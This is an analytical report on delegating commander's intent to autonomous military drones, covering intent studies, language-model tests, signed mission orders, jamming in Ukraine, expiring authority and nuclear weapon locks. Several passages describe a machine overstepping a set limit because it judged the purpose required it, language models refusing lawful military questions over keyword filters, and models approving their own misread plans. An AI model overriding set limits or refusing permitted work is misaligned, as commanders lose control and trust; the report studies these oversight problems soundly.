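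Lawrence Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught behavioural sciences at West Point, studied this question in four active-duty American battalions and published the results in *Military Review* (2000). Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, then spent a week with the staff writing a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion had another week to write their own orders and brief them back. They thought the exercise was just practice in writing orders.

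Shattuck then presented two reports that upset the plan. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion's wider aims. In the other, they had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described what they expected each company commander to do, and later compared this with what the company commanders had actually decided.

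Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders judged that 17 (53 per cent) matched their intent. Shattuck had doubts about six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the match rate falls to 11 of 32, or 34 per cent.

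Officers who matched their commander referred to the intent statement and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally ignored the statement, and some stuck to their assigned mission after events had made it obsolete. How long they had worked for their battalion commander, from one week to 21 months, made no apparent difference. This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity lets subordinates fill in what an order leaves out, though sixteen officers are too few to settle the question.

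Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, argues in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009) that the study was wrong to test whether company commanders matched their superior's solution, because mission command requires only that they stay within the bounds of the intent. Some of the 15 decisions that the battalion commanders rejected may have met that standard. The true rate of acceptable decisions was therefore probably higher than 34 per cent, by an unknown amount.

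Commanders are also partly to blame for misunderstandings. Stewart cites a study by the psychologist Gary Klein of 35 intent statements from American training exercises. Only eight gave the mission's higher-level goals, and more than a third of the content repeated the plan given elsewhere in the order. Software that searched such statements for the mission's purpose would often find none.

Officers can act on brief statements of intent because they already know a great deal. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann distinguish explicit intent, which the commander states, from implicit intent, the much larger set of personal, military and cultural expectations that the commander assumes subordinates share. For example, the captain knows not to stop the trucks by flooding the valley, even though the order doesn't mention it. A machine receives the explicit intent with its order, but its designers have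 to supply the implicit intent.

### A jammed drone with a list of tasks

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute proposed a modest way to give a drone part of an intent in a July 2025 article for the Modern War Institute. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and drones that fly themselves usually follow a rigid plan. In Corbett's example, a ground unit sends small drones to find enemy weapons for its artillery to attack:

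1. Before launch, the unit loads a list of the enemy systems it most wants to find, in order of importance, and the areas where it expects to find them.
2. Jamming cuts the link, and each drone falls back on its stored tasks.
3. The drone flies to the areas one after another. If satellite navigation fails too, it estimates its position from motion sensors and a map that it builds of its surroundings.
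4. Recognition software searches the camera images for anything on the list.
5. If the software finds a match, the drone calculates the target's coordinates.
6. The drone flies back to where it lost the link, and on toward its operator, until it can send the coordinates and receive new instructions.

The drone in this example never fires, although its report would probably lead other units to do so. The return trip would also make the report less useful. If a drone finds a rocket launcher ten kilometres beyond radio contact and flies back at 60 kilometres an hour, it takes ten minutes to regain contact. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be five kilometres away by then.

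Corbett calls this a version of commander's intent, but it leaves out most of the intent. It concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest to turn into machine instructions, and Corbett acknowledges that even some of these convert poorly. The drone's tasks in the example are also much narrower than the captain's. "Control the river crossings" covered a ford that nobody had mentioned, but the drone can only visit listed places and look for listed objects. If the launchers moved to a wood outside those places, it would miss them.

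This narrowness makes the proposal easy to combine with a signed mission order, since a panel can read a list of areas and targets and judge what the list permits. Corbett did not report a test of the proposal. Corbett thought the necessary technologies existed, but no single military drone combined them.

### Autonomy from launch

David Petraeus, a retired American general who commanded the coalition forces in Iraq and later in Afghanistan, co-wrote *The Autonomous Battlefield* in *Foreign Affairs* (Petraeus and Flanagan, 2026). The article predicts a more ambitious arrangement, "autonomy from launch", in which whole formations of air, ground and sea machines carry out a mission without an operator from the start. The machines would coordinate with one another, adapt to changing conditions and choose among authorized actions. People would monitor them and could retask or recall them as long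 as communications lasted.

The article acknowledges that this exists "only in fledgling form". Thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with millions that operators steer remotely. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive to use only unmanned systems. But human pilots controlled the machines and coordinated them by watching shared video.

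Petraeus and Flanagan tell commanders to translate their intent into terms precise enough for machines by specifying boundaries, time limits, targets, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting. A commander might let the machines attack armoured vehicles in a certain corridor but require human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. These terms are nearly the same as the fields in a signed mission order. The article warns that the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose, but a panel could approve the terms before launch without slowing the fighting afterwards.

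Petraeus and Flanagan also want commanders to specify what a machine should do in conditions they did not foresee. Since commanders cannot write specific instructions for such conditions, they can only give a general fallback, such as stopping or returning, or rely on software to work out what they would have wanted. The fallback is easy to program but would let the trucks cross at the ford. Petraeus and Flanagan reserve some judgments for people, including when to escalate and whether a strike serves political aims, but the captain's decision at the ford was an ordinary tactical one.

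Some companies already offer software that turns intent into tasks. Lattice, made by the American weapons company Anduril, lets one operator direct a team of unmanned vehicles. It breaks the operator's high-level intent into separate tasks for the team, according to Gerald Mako in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026). Lattice's AI can propose lethal action but cannot authorize it.

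The best-documented flight test provides little evidence about that translation. In February 2026, Anduril's uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A Fury, switched in mid-flight between Lattice and a competing program, Shield AI's Hivemind, and completed the same mission points under both. This showed that the aircraft can change software without landing and that both programs can carry out set tasks, but not whether either can derive sensible tasks from a statement of purpose. Mako gives no figures on how often Lattice's proposals match what the operator wanted. Mako is fairly favourable to these designs but warns that operators may trust them too readily and that proprietary software is hard to validate fully for use under jamming.

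### Tests of language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are the obvious candidates for interpreting intent because they can read an order in plain English. In 2025, Corbett found little research on this in a military context. Published experiments still seem scarce, and those available test only parts of the problem.

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) had four small open models direct drones, ground vehicles and robots at a simulated checkpoint with four gates. The ten commands ranged from "Hold all positions" to a report of unknown vehicles approaching two gates at once. For each command, a program looked up the three most relevant rules and the state of every machine, and the model replied with a list of machines and actions. The same model, given different instructions,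 then judged the plan and its result.

Gemma, the smallest model, succeeded on all ten commands. LLaMA succeeded on eight according to the judge, but on only seven under a stricter check that it took every required action and obeyed every rule. The judge's scores for each type of command imply nine successes for Mistral and two for Qwen. These rates are very rough because a single failure lowers a model's success rate by ten percentage points. The judge is also a weak safeguard, since a model that misreads an order may approve its own misreading.

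One command was to send everything to the east gate immediately, although a rule required at least one machine at every gate. Some models complied and left other gates empty. The strict check counted this as a failure, but the judge could still accept it if the checkpoint as a whole seemed adequately watched. A few lines of ordinary code could have counted the machines at each gate and blocked the move. Asking a model to weigh a limit like this one against the purpose makes the system less reliable.

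In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models' knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models' average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, while guessing among the three options would score about 33. The models generally did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

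Even a perfect score would not show that a model has good judgment. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by recognizing this standard, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), another benchmark, compares how well models follow targeting law and how much civilian harm they tolerate. These are also different from understanding what a commander wants.

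Solanki's team and Johns's team mostly tested older or small models, so the best current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a drone out of contact can use only a model that fits on board, so the results for small models are still relevant.

Shattuck's method would make a better test of intent. Researchers could give a model a battalion order, then present it with a blocked mission or an early success. The battalion commander would judge its decision alongside those of several captains, without knowing which was the model's. To meet Stewart's objection, the commander should say whether each decision falls within the intent, even if it differs from the one he or she expected.

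A model would not have to be perfect to do as well as Shattuck's company commanders. But it could be more dangerous even with the same error rate, because forty drones with the same software might all misread an order in the same way at the same time, whereas the commanders made a variety of mistakes.

### Does the case for initiative apply to machines?

The argument for letting the captain decide was that people near the fighting have better information and can act sooner. Both points apply to a drone above the river, perhaps more strongly than to the captain. But the argument also depended on the captain being about as able as the battalion commander, and the published tests do not establish this for machines. They better support letting a machine choose its route or the sequence in which it searches permitted areas, where mistakes usually do less harm, than letting it decide that the purpose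 justifies going beyond its orders.

Mission command also depends on trust. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), a monograph by a U.S. Air Force major, argues that mission command suits these weapons well. Commanders would build trust through testing and shared experience, then give a weapon more or less freedom according to the risk. Michael cites a survey in which troops who direct air strikes considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. This suggests that familiarity increases trust, but the drones had human pilots on the ground, so the survey is a poor guide to trust in a machine's own decisions.

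Robert Bunker, a security scholar, was more sceptical in a 2020 paper for the Association of the U.S. Army. As AUSA summarizes it, machines lack morals and emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares the main title *Meaningful Human Command* with Devitt's, revised Bunker's assessment of which principles can apply to machines:

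| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Shared understanding | Applies in part | Applies, if a working model of the mission counts as understanding |
| Commander's intent | Applies in part | Applies |
| Mission orders | Applies in part | Applies |
| Disciplined initiative | Applies in part | Applies within set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Applies | Applies |

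Hepworth and colleagues call their approach "human command, AI-supported control". The human commander keeps command, setting the intent and remaining responsible for the outcome, but can give a machine control over how to carry out the mission. They make this division less clear by also proposing that a machine could split up its mission and delegate the parts to other machines, and that robots should have the equivalent of a rank.

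Their more favourable assessment rests largely on a fictional story in which a robotic vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital by a concealed route. The vehicle has orders to notify the commander and recommend a course of action if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives.

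Most commanders would be glad of that decision, which closely resembles the captain's at the ford. But the vehicle's software relaxed a limit because it calculated that the purpose required it. If the vehicle had carried weapons and the limit had been the edge of a town, the same ability to relax limits could have been disastrous. A signed order with a hard limit would have stopped the vehicle at the tree, unless the signers had allowed for a longer detour. The story also can't show how often a real machine would choose well, because its writers decided that this one would choose well.

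A drone also cannot be held accountable for departing from orders, as a captain can. The captain may be court-martialed or promoted for it, and so has a personal reason to be careful. With a drone, the commander and the people who built and approved it have to answer for what it does. A commander who expects to be blamed for the actions of forty drones has good reason to write narrow orders, even in an army that teaches mission command.

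Finally, a good subordinate sometimes refuses. Stewart retells a story about a Prussian major who blamed a tactical error on his superior's order. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major in the belief that he "would know when not to obey". Colonel Kim showed similar judgment when he kept the helicopters out of Seoul's airspace.

Language models can refuse as well, but sometimes for poor reasons. In the test by Johns and colleagues, a few models declined to answer questions about weapons control, apparently because terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered filters against violence. Johns and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure, which makes sense when the questions concern lawful conduct. But a model that had learned only to stop refusing military requests would be no help against an order like the one in Seoul. To refuse that order while accepting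 lawful ones, it would have to understand what the president was trying to do.

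## What can a gated force do when it loses contact?

A drone that cannot work out what its commander would want has only its existing order to go on once it loses its link. Drones in Ukraine lose their links constantly. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, and most systems then crash or drift off course.

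### Jamming in Ukraine

Contact is hardest to keep in the kill zone, where drones see and attack almost anything that moves. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) puts the zone at 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) wide on both sides of the front. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontline zone of 50 to 60 kilometres that includes a kill zone of 20 to 30. These figures measure the reach of drones, not of jammers, though the two overlap heavily. Jamming also happens far from the front. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit near the Belarusian border that jams drones on their way to Kyiv.

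A force can lose contact without being jammed. Restrictions on American satellite services in autumn 2026 exposed how much Ukraine relied on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

One way to avoid jamming is to use fibre-optic drones, which receive commands and send video through a thin trailing cable instead of by radio. These now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). But the cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and Kostiuk and colleagues give the usual range of Russian models as 10 to 25 kilometres. A 50-kilometre spool now costs about $2,500, up from about $300, the Kyiv Independent reports, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little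 as $350.

A cable keeps a drone connected to its operator, who can still give live approval, but the operator may have no working radio to reach a panel at corps headquarters.

The other answer is automated terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often breaks the link. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank that would have been impossible without the software. Short-range drones got it on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, and that most Hornet strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

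CSIS finds that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and do the rest itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest. In most of today's strikes, the drone loses contact after a person has chosen the target. A fully autonomous force could lose contact before any target was chosen, and the orders it had been given would then matter much more.

### Why a signed order survives jamming

A drone can store its order, the signers' public keys and the software for checking signatures before it takes off. It can then verify the signatures without radio contact, whereas live approval requires a message and a reply for every attack.

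Russian attacks on Kyiv show that instructions loaded before launch can survive jamming. Ukraine's two zones of electronic interference over the city stop Shahed drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio control. Autonomous Shaheds still get through, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. A signed order loaded before launch would also survive, since jamming does not erase a drone's memory.

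Jamming can still interfere with the limits in the order, especially the limit on area. During Ukraine's 2023 offensive, Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur precision artillery shells from 70 per cent to 6 per cent, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. A drone that navigates by satellite could likewise calculate that it was at the bridge when it was over the town.

Some Ukrainian drones avoid this problem by comparing the roads and rivers under their cameras with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains. This probably works less well in fog or over open water. A drone that can estimate its position error can also leave a margin. If the error could be as much as 200 metres, a drone with permission to attack within one kilometre of the bridge should stay within 800 metres. That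 leaves it 64 per cent of the original area, and it would also have to stay 200 metres further from the waterworks.

### How long should authority last?

Time-limited authority is permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. Suppose the drones renew their authority whenever they have contact, so that every outage begins just after a renewal. Suppose also that outages last two hours on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones rare. The chance that an outage outlasts a limit of *L* hours is then

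*e*^(−*L*/2)

| Time limit | Outages in which authority expires before contact returns | Longest time a cut-off force can act after its order is revoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61% | 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 5% | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 0.2% | 12 hours |

A longer limit interrupts fewer missions but gives a cut-off force more time to act on an order that its superiors have cancelled. In a coup, plotters might cut the link to stop a revocation from arriving. In Seoul, drones with twelve hours of authority and no working link could have kept blocking the National Assembly's doors until morning. A sensible rule might be a limit of one hour at home, where communications are usually good, and twelve at the front.

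The 5 per cent figure depends on frequent renewal. If the brigade renewed a six-hour order only when it ran out, outages would begin at random points in the six hours, and authority would expire before contact returned in 32 per cent of them. But officers who must renew authority every few minutes will want a server to do it for them. With automatic renewal, drones that lost contact would still stop eventually, but nobody would be reconsidering the mission.

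Real outages are also not random, because an enemy who learns that the limit is six hours can jam for six hours and then attack. None of these limits would matter in flight for a small drone whose battery lasts half an hour. They matter more for boats, ground robots and drones waiting in a launch box, which a company that has lost contact might want to use the next day.

### Losing permissions in steps

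Authority does not have to end all at once. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, a preprint posted in January, proposes that disconnected systems lose their privileges gradually. Before a mission, a commander, a lawyer and a safety official would all sign a package containing the system's limits, machine-readable rules of engagement and a schedule for reducing its authority. This is closer to threshold approval than the designs that leave the mission to one commander. The default schedule, which planners could change for each mission, is:

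| Time since last verified contact | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Everything in the signed package |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sense, classify and report, but not recommend attacks |
| 48 to 72 hours | Sense passively and report its own status |
| Over 72 hours | Protect itself and run a locator beacon |

The force loses its most dangerous permissions first, and a sensor that has been out of contact for two days can still be useful. But the schedule is slow. The first reduction comes after 24 hours, so a plotter who cut the link would have a full day with every permission intact. With outages averaging two hours, fewer than one in 100,000 would last that long, so a force would almost never reach the first reduction by accident.

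An enemy who captures a system could also turn back its clock to restore expired authority. To prevent this, Campbell would use a tamper-detecting clock and a protected counter that can only go up. If the clock's battery fails and the date resets to 1970, the system should drop to zero authority instead of treating the order as current. Campbell warns that systems without this protected hardware should not rely on the schedule for security-critical decisions.

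The preprint estimates that the checks would together add about 15 milliseconds to each decision on a fairly capable onboard processor, or about 65 on a simple microcontroller. It puts the extra load on a slow radio link at 0.5 per cent, because systems would seldom send full signatures. A fully signed report is 3,428 bytes instead of 123, so sending it at 9,600 bits per second would take nearly three seconds instead of a tenth of a second.

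Campbell's evaluation is analytical, with no prototype. The cryptographic timings come from published benchmarks, but those for checking limits and watching for abnormal behaviour are engineering estimates. The delays are small enough that even a large error would probably not matter for a drone following a truck. The package itself raises harder questions, since Campbell acknowledges that it may capture a commander's intent incompletely, and the two worked scenarios involve surveillance drones that are not allowed to attack on their own and ground sensors that only detect and report.

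### Contract at once, recover slowly

A force that loses permissions also needs a rule for getting them back. Laichter and Moroziuk describe how a Ukrainian unit exploits a bad rule. Some Russian drones turn back toward where they last had a good signal when jamming begins, and move forward again when it stops. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. Corbett's scouts, which also fly back to regain contact, might be vulnerable to the same trick.

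The enemy could also manipulate an armed drone's permission to fire. Burak Oktenli, who earlier argued for a separate authority check, describes this risk in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. In the article's example, a loitering munition loses its link and its satellite positioning, and correctly gives up its widest permissions. Then the link briefly returns, or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software restores all the permissions at the first good reading, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by controlling when the readings look good.

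Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." It would make a jammed weapon wait for steady evidence or outside confirmation before it fired again. A thermostat similarly switches the heating off at one temperature and on again at a lower one, so that the boiler does not keep starting and stopping. The right delay for a weapon would vary. A defensive system facing a mass attack might need to recover in seconds, while a munition near civilians could wait much longer.

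Oktenli proposes that, before a weapon enters service, its developers list the evidence each kind of action requires. A restored permission would be valid only for the evidence that justified it, so it would lapse if the weapon switched to another target before firing. Testers would try to defeat the recovery rule, for instance with pulses of interference, and record what the weapon was allowed to do at each moment.

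Evidence can restore a drone's permission only while the order behind it is still valid. Once the order has expired, the drone needs a new signature, even if it has a clear view of the target. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots in general, similarly holds that a robot should resume work only after the fault is gone and someone has renewed its authority.

Slow recovery has a drawback that Oktenli does not discuss. If a drone needs five minutes of good evidence to regain its permission to fire, an enemy could keep it from firing by jamming it for ten seconds every five minutes. Transmitting about 3 per cent of the time, the jammer would use little power and be hard to find. Confirmation from an independent sensor would help, unless the same pulse disrupted that sensor too.

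### Can an enemy jam its way to safety?

Oktenli does consider a related objection. If jamming makes a weapon give up permissions, an enemy could jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon will not attack. Oktenli replies that keeping full authority when the evidence is poor would not defeat the jamming: "It simply converts uncertainty into permission." Oktenli would instead have commanders decide in advance what a weapon may still do in each degraded state. A weapon might lose permission to attack but still navigate, track targets, relay messages or return to base. Or it might keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agreed.

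For the drones at the bridge, such a plan might look like this:

| What the drone has lost | What it may still do | What it must stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Everything in its order until expiry | Nothing, but it cannot receive a wider order |
| Satellite position | Attack where its cameras place it well inside the area | Attack near the edge of the area |
| Clear view of the target | Follow and record | Attack |
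| Valid order, because it has expired | Fly home | Follow or attack |

This reply answers only part of the objection. If a drone follows trucks without attacking them, the trucks still cross the river, so in the last two cases the enemy does get a sanctuary of sorts. But losing the radio link alone need not create one, since the permission to attack is already on board. A force that requires live approval for every shot gives the enemy a sanctuary wherever jamming works. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Russian jamming had not kept up with Ukraine's AI-guided strike drones, because these drones do not need a link to an operator.

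Signers could shrink the sanctuary further by listing jammers among the permitted targets. A jammer has to transmit, so a drone with the right receiver could find it without satellite navigation or outside help.

Stopping can be a useful fallback, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that it can be dangerous when a robot is supporting a person or holding something hazardous. A ground robot carrying a wounded soldier, for example, should not halt in the kill zone when its order expires.

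### Is a battlefield map a checkpoint?

Michael Carey, the president of the American Society for AI, proposes building permissions into the map. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published by the Lieber Institute in August 2026, he calls the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead" in Ukraine. Such approval depends on a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and the war has undermined all three.

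Under the proposal, commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and set a maximum level of autonomy for each over a fixed period. Every weapon would have a certified rating for the tasks it can perform reliably. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a weapon with a suitable rating could attack certain targets on its own. In a cell with a hospital, only a weapon with a higher rating could do so, and others would need direct human control. A drone would carry a map of the cells and their limits from launch and change its behaviour as it crossed between cells. When a period expired, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode.

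Armed forces already use maps in this way. They open and close "kill boxes", areas where aircraft may attack under agreed conditions, and mark places where nobody may fire. Carey's scheme would add a level of autonomy to these measures. It would also handle a flight that crosses a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground better than one rule for the whole journey would.

The map resembles a mission-level checkpoint because a person sets limits on place, time and target before launch, and the drone can enforce them without a link. But the map permits activity in an area instead of approving a mission. Once a cell is open, a commander could send any number of drones there for any purpose. Carey also leaves the map to the commander and does not require anyone else to sign it.

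The scheme would be especially weak against a coup. The cell containing parliament would presumably have the lowest ceiling, requiring direct human control. An obedient operator could still steer the drones to the parliament's doors without breaking any rule, because the ceiling limits how independently the drones act, not where they may go.

Drawing the map would also take a lot of work. A district of 30 by 20 kilometres contains 2,400 cells if each is 500 metres across. Officers who spent one minute on every cell every six hours would need 160 working hours a day. They could skip unchanged cells, but someone would have to know which those were. Carey expects AI to draft the maps eventually, with people making the final decisions. But an officer who approved hundreds of machine-drawn cells an hour would be doing much the same thing as the operators Carey criticizes for approving machine-chosen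 targets in seconds.

A panel could make the map a real checkpoint by signing it, limiting the number of drones in each cell and closing some cells to drones. One signature could then cover a day of small missions, which commanders would welcome. But a drone out of contact would still be using the map it took off with, and if refugees had since walked into a cell marked empty, the drone would still treat that cell as empty.

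## How have armed forces received locks and approvals imposed from above?

No armed force has yet fought under signed mission orders, but several have operated under similar controls. Presidents have put coded locks on nuclear weapons, governments have approved bombing targets one by one, and air-defence crews fire only within the limits of a standing permission. Officers resisted some of these controls for decades and accepted others as routine.

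### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the correct code. The United States developed these locks largely because its allies had access to American weapons. Around 1960, German and Turkish aircraft stood ready for take-off with allied pilots in the cockpit and American nuclear bombs on board. At one airfield, visiting American inspectors found that the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

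President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. His government feared that an ally might seize a weapon, and also feared "a psychotic attempt to fire one". His *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* of June 1962 committed the United States to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those in American hands.

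Parts of the US military resisted locks on nuclear weapons for years. Officers feared that a lock might fail in a war and that they would lose some independence. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying conflict the "always/never" problem. As War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* summarizes it, states want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never to work otherwise. A lock helps with the second goal but can only hurt the first, for which a bomber commander is mainly responsible.

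Officers became more willing to accept locks when they saw that, in a crisis, they could spread locked weapons over many bases and still keep control of their use. A single attack would then be less likely to destroy or capture them all. Even so, installation was slow. In 1974, when two NATO members were close to war with each other, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks. Fitting locks to the rest took two more years.

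These locks are a precedent for central authorization but not for threshold approval, because they enforce the decision of one person, the president. The War on the Rocks article argues against requiring several people to authorize a nuclear strike, even when the president's stability is in doubt.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A force can also accept a lock but leave it effectively open. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said the U.S. Air Force did this with its Minuteman missiles. According to Blair, the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000 until 1977, and every crew knew it. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he described telling this to Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, who had believed the locks worked.

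The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had been "00000000". The military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with passages from the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual, the code switches would normally be set to eight zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. A 1978 manual added that step. The official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, described a 1977 programme to remove the unlocking code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with the order to fire.

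The dispute is therefore about the years before 1977, since both sides agree that crews needed an outside code afterwards. Blair's documents are specific, and the command's history supports his central point that crews once had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. But the documents come from one party to the argument, and the Air Force has denied the claim to Congress. Even with a code of eight zeros, a lone officer could not have launched the missiles, because launching also took two people to turn keys and check the order against codes from a safe, according to HuffPost, which cited the Air Force's museum.

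Whoever is right about the zeros, Blair offers a useful explanation of the 1977 change. He says Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it let one officer sleep during a shift. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, and a real code made up for it. Rear Admiral W. J. Holland, a retired American submariner, gives a different history in a letter in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*. As he understood it, the Air Force chose the locks itself when it cut launch crews from four people to two. Blair and Holland differ over the date but agree that the Air Force used the lock to replace people it no longer wanted to pay for.

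The Air Force now describes outside codes as routine. A code controller quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling a missile, which the crew must do before it can vote to launch, to cocking a pistol.

### Why submarines went without

American missile submarines began patrols in 1960 and had no comparable lock until about 1997. Instead, the launch procedure required many people to cooperate, so a captain who wanted to start a war would have had to persuade or deceive much of the crew.

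The usual explanation for the exemption is that radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a code might not arrive. One contributor to a debate published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) called the links to submarines few, fragile and one-way. Holland, on the other side, dismissed this as folklore and said that submarines began to receive a message before the missile silos did. If he was right, poor communications were a weak reason to refuse a lock, because a code could travel with the launch order. A lock would have mattered if the links were fragile, because after an attack that destroyed the transmitters, a crew with no lock could still physically fire without the order its rules required.

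Naval officers also argued against locks by appealing to the character of officers and crews. Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game about the submarine force, complained in a letter to the Naval Submarine League that advocates of locks did not understand "special trust and confidence", a phrase from American officers' commissions. He conceded that some critics sensibly feared accidental war, but worried that locks would make the missiles less reliable and so weaken deterrence and the Navy's position. Holland also thought that advocates of locks undervalued the selection and training of crews. He attributed the demand for locks partly to supporters of land-based missiles, which competed with submarines for money.

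The eventual solution kept the crew's procedure but made launch also require a key locked in a safe on board. Nobody on the submarine knows the combination until it arrives with the launch order.

The Royal Navy has never accepted even that. A British proposal for coded locks in 1966 drew the reply that it would be "invidious" to suggest that naval officers might defy clear orders, according to WSWS (2007), a socialist news site relying on a BBC investigation. The government dropped the idea, and the Royal Air Force's bombs had no locks either. In 1978 the defence secretary was asked whether submarines had devices to stop commanders firing on their own initiative, and said only that existing measures kept the weapons under "the closest political control" (Hansard, 1978).

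The strongest British argument against requiring a code from London to fire the submarines' nuclear weapons is that an enemy could then disarm the submarines by destroying the city. Gower (2019) explains in *United Kingdom* that each prime minister instead writes a sealed letter to the submarine commanders, to be opened only after long checks suggest that an attack has devastated the country. According to Gower, a rear admiral who once oversaw nuclear policy in the defence ministry, the system therefore has no physical or electronic locks of this kind and relies on people as safeguards. Two operators handle the prime minister's order at every stage, and two officers other than the captain authenticate it on board.

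An exchange below Gower's paper shows that officers trusted with nuclear weapons may set their own conditions for firing them. Robert Forsyth, who had served as captain and second-in-command in Polaris submarines during the Cold War, wrote that he and his fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower replied that, if this was true, they had conspired to disobey explicit orders. A lock can stop an unauthorized launch, but it could not have made them carry out an authorized one. Someone worried about a criminal order might find their agreement reassuring, much like the hesitation of the officers in Seoul.

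### Approving targets over Kosovo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so these locks have never held up a battle, but target approvals repeatedly held up NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. The alliance bombed for 78 days to make Yugoslav forces leave Kosovo. Its member governments authorized the campaign in phases, and the most powerful also reviewed sensitive targets, with presidents and prime ministers sometimes reviewing them personally. France objected to several, including bridges in Belgrade.

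Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air operation, thought this spared the enemy's leaders when heavy bombing would have shocked them most. He told a Senate committee that October that he would have cut Belgrade's power and destroyed bridges over the Danube on the first night. He objected mainly to what the governments refused, but also to an approval process that let one ally's doubts hold back another's aircraft.

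Short obeyed anyway, and NATO aircraft did not attack targets that the governments had ruled out. But for reasons of secrecy, the Americans kept some missions out of the shared system by issuing a separate national tasking order for stealth bombers and cruise missiles. Shared approval works only if all the forces have to obtain it, and the French defence ministry complained afterwards that part of the campaign had run outside NATO's procedures.

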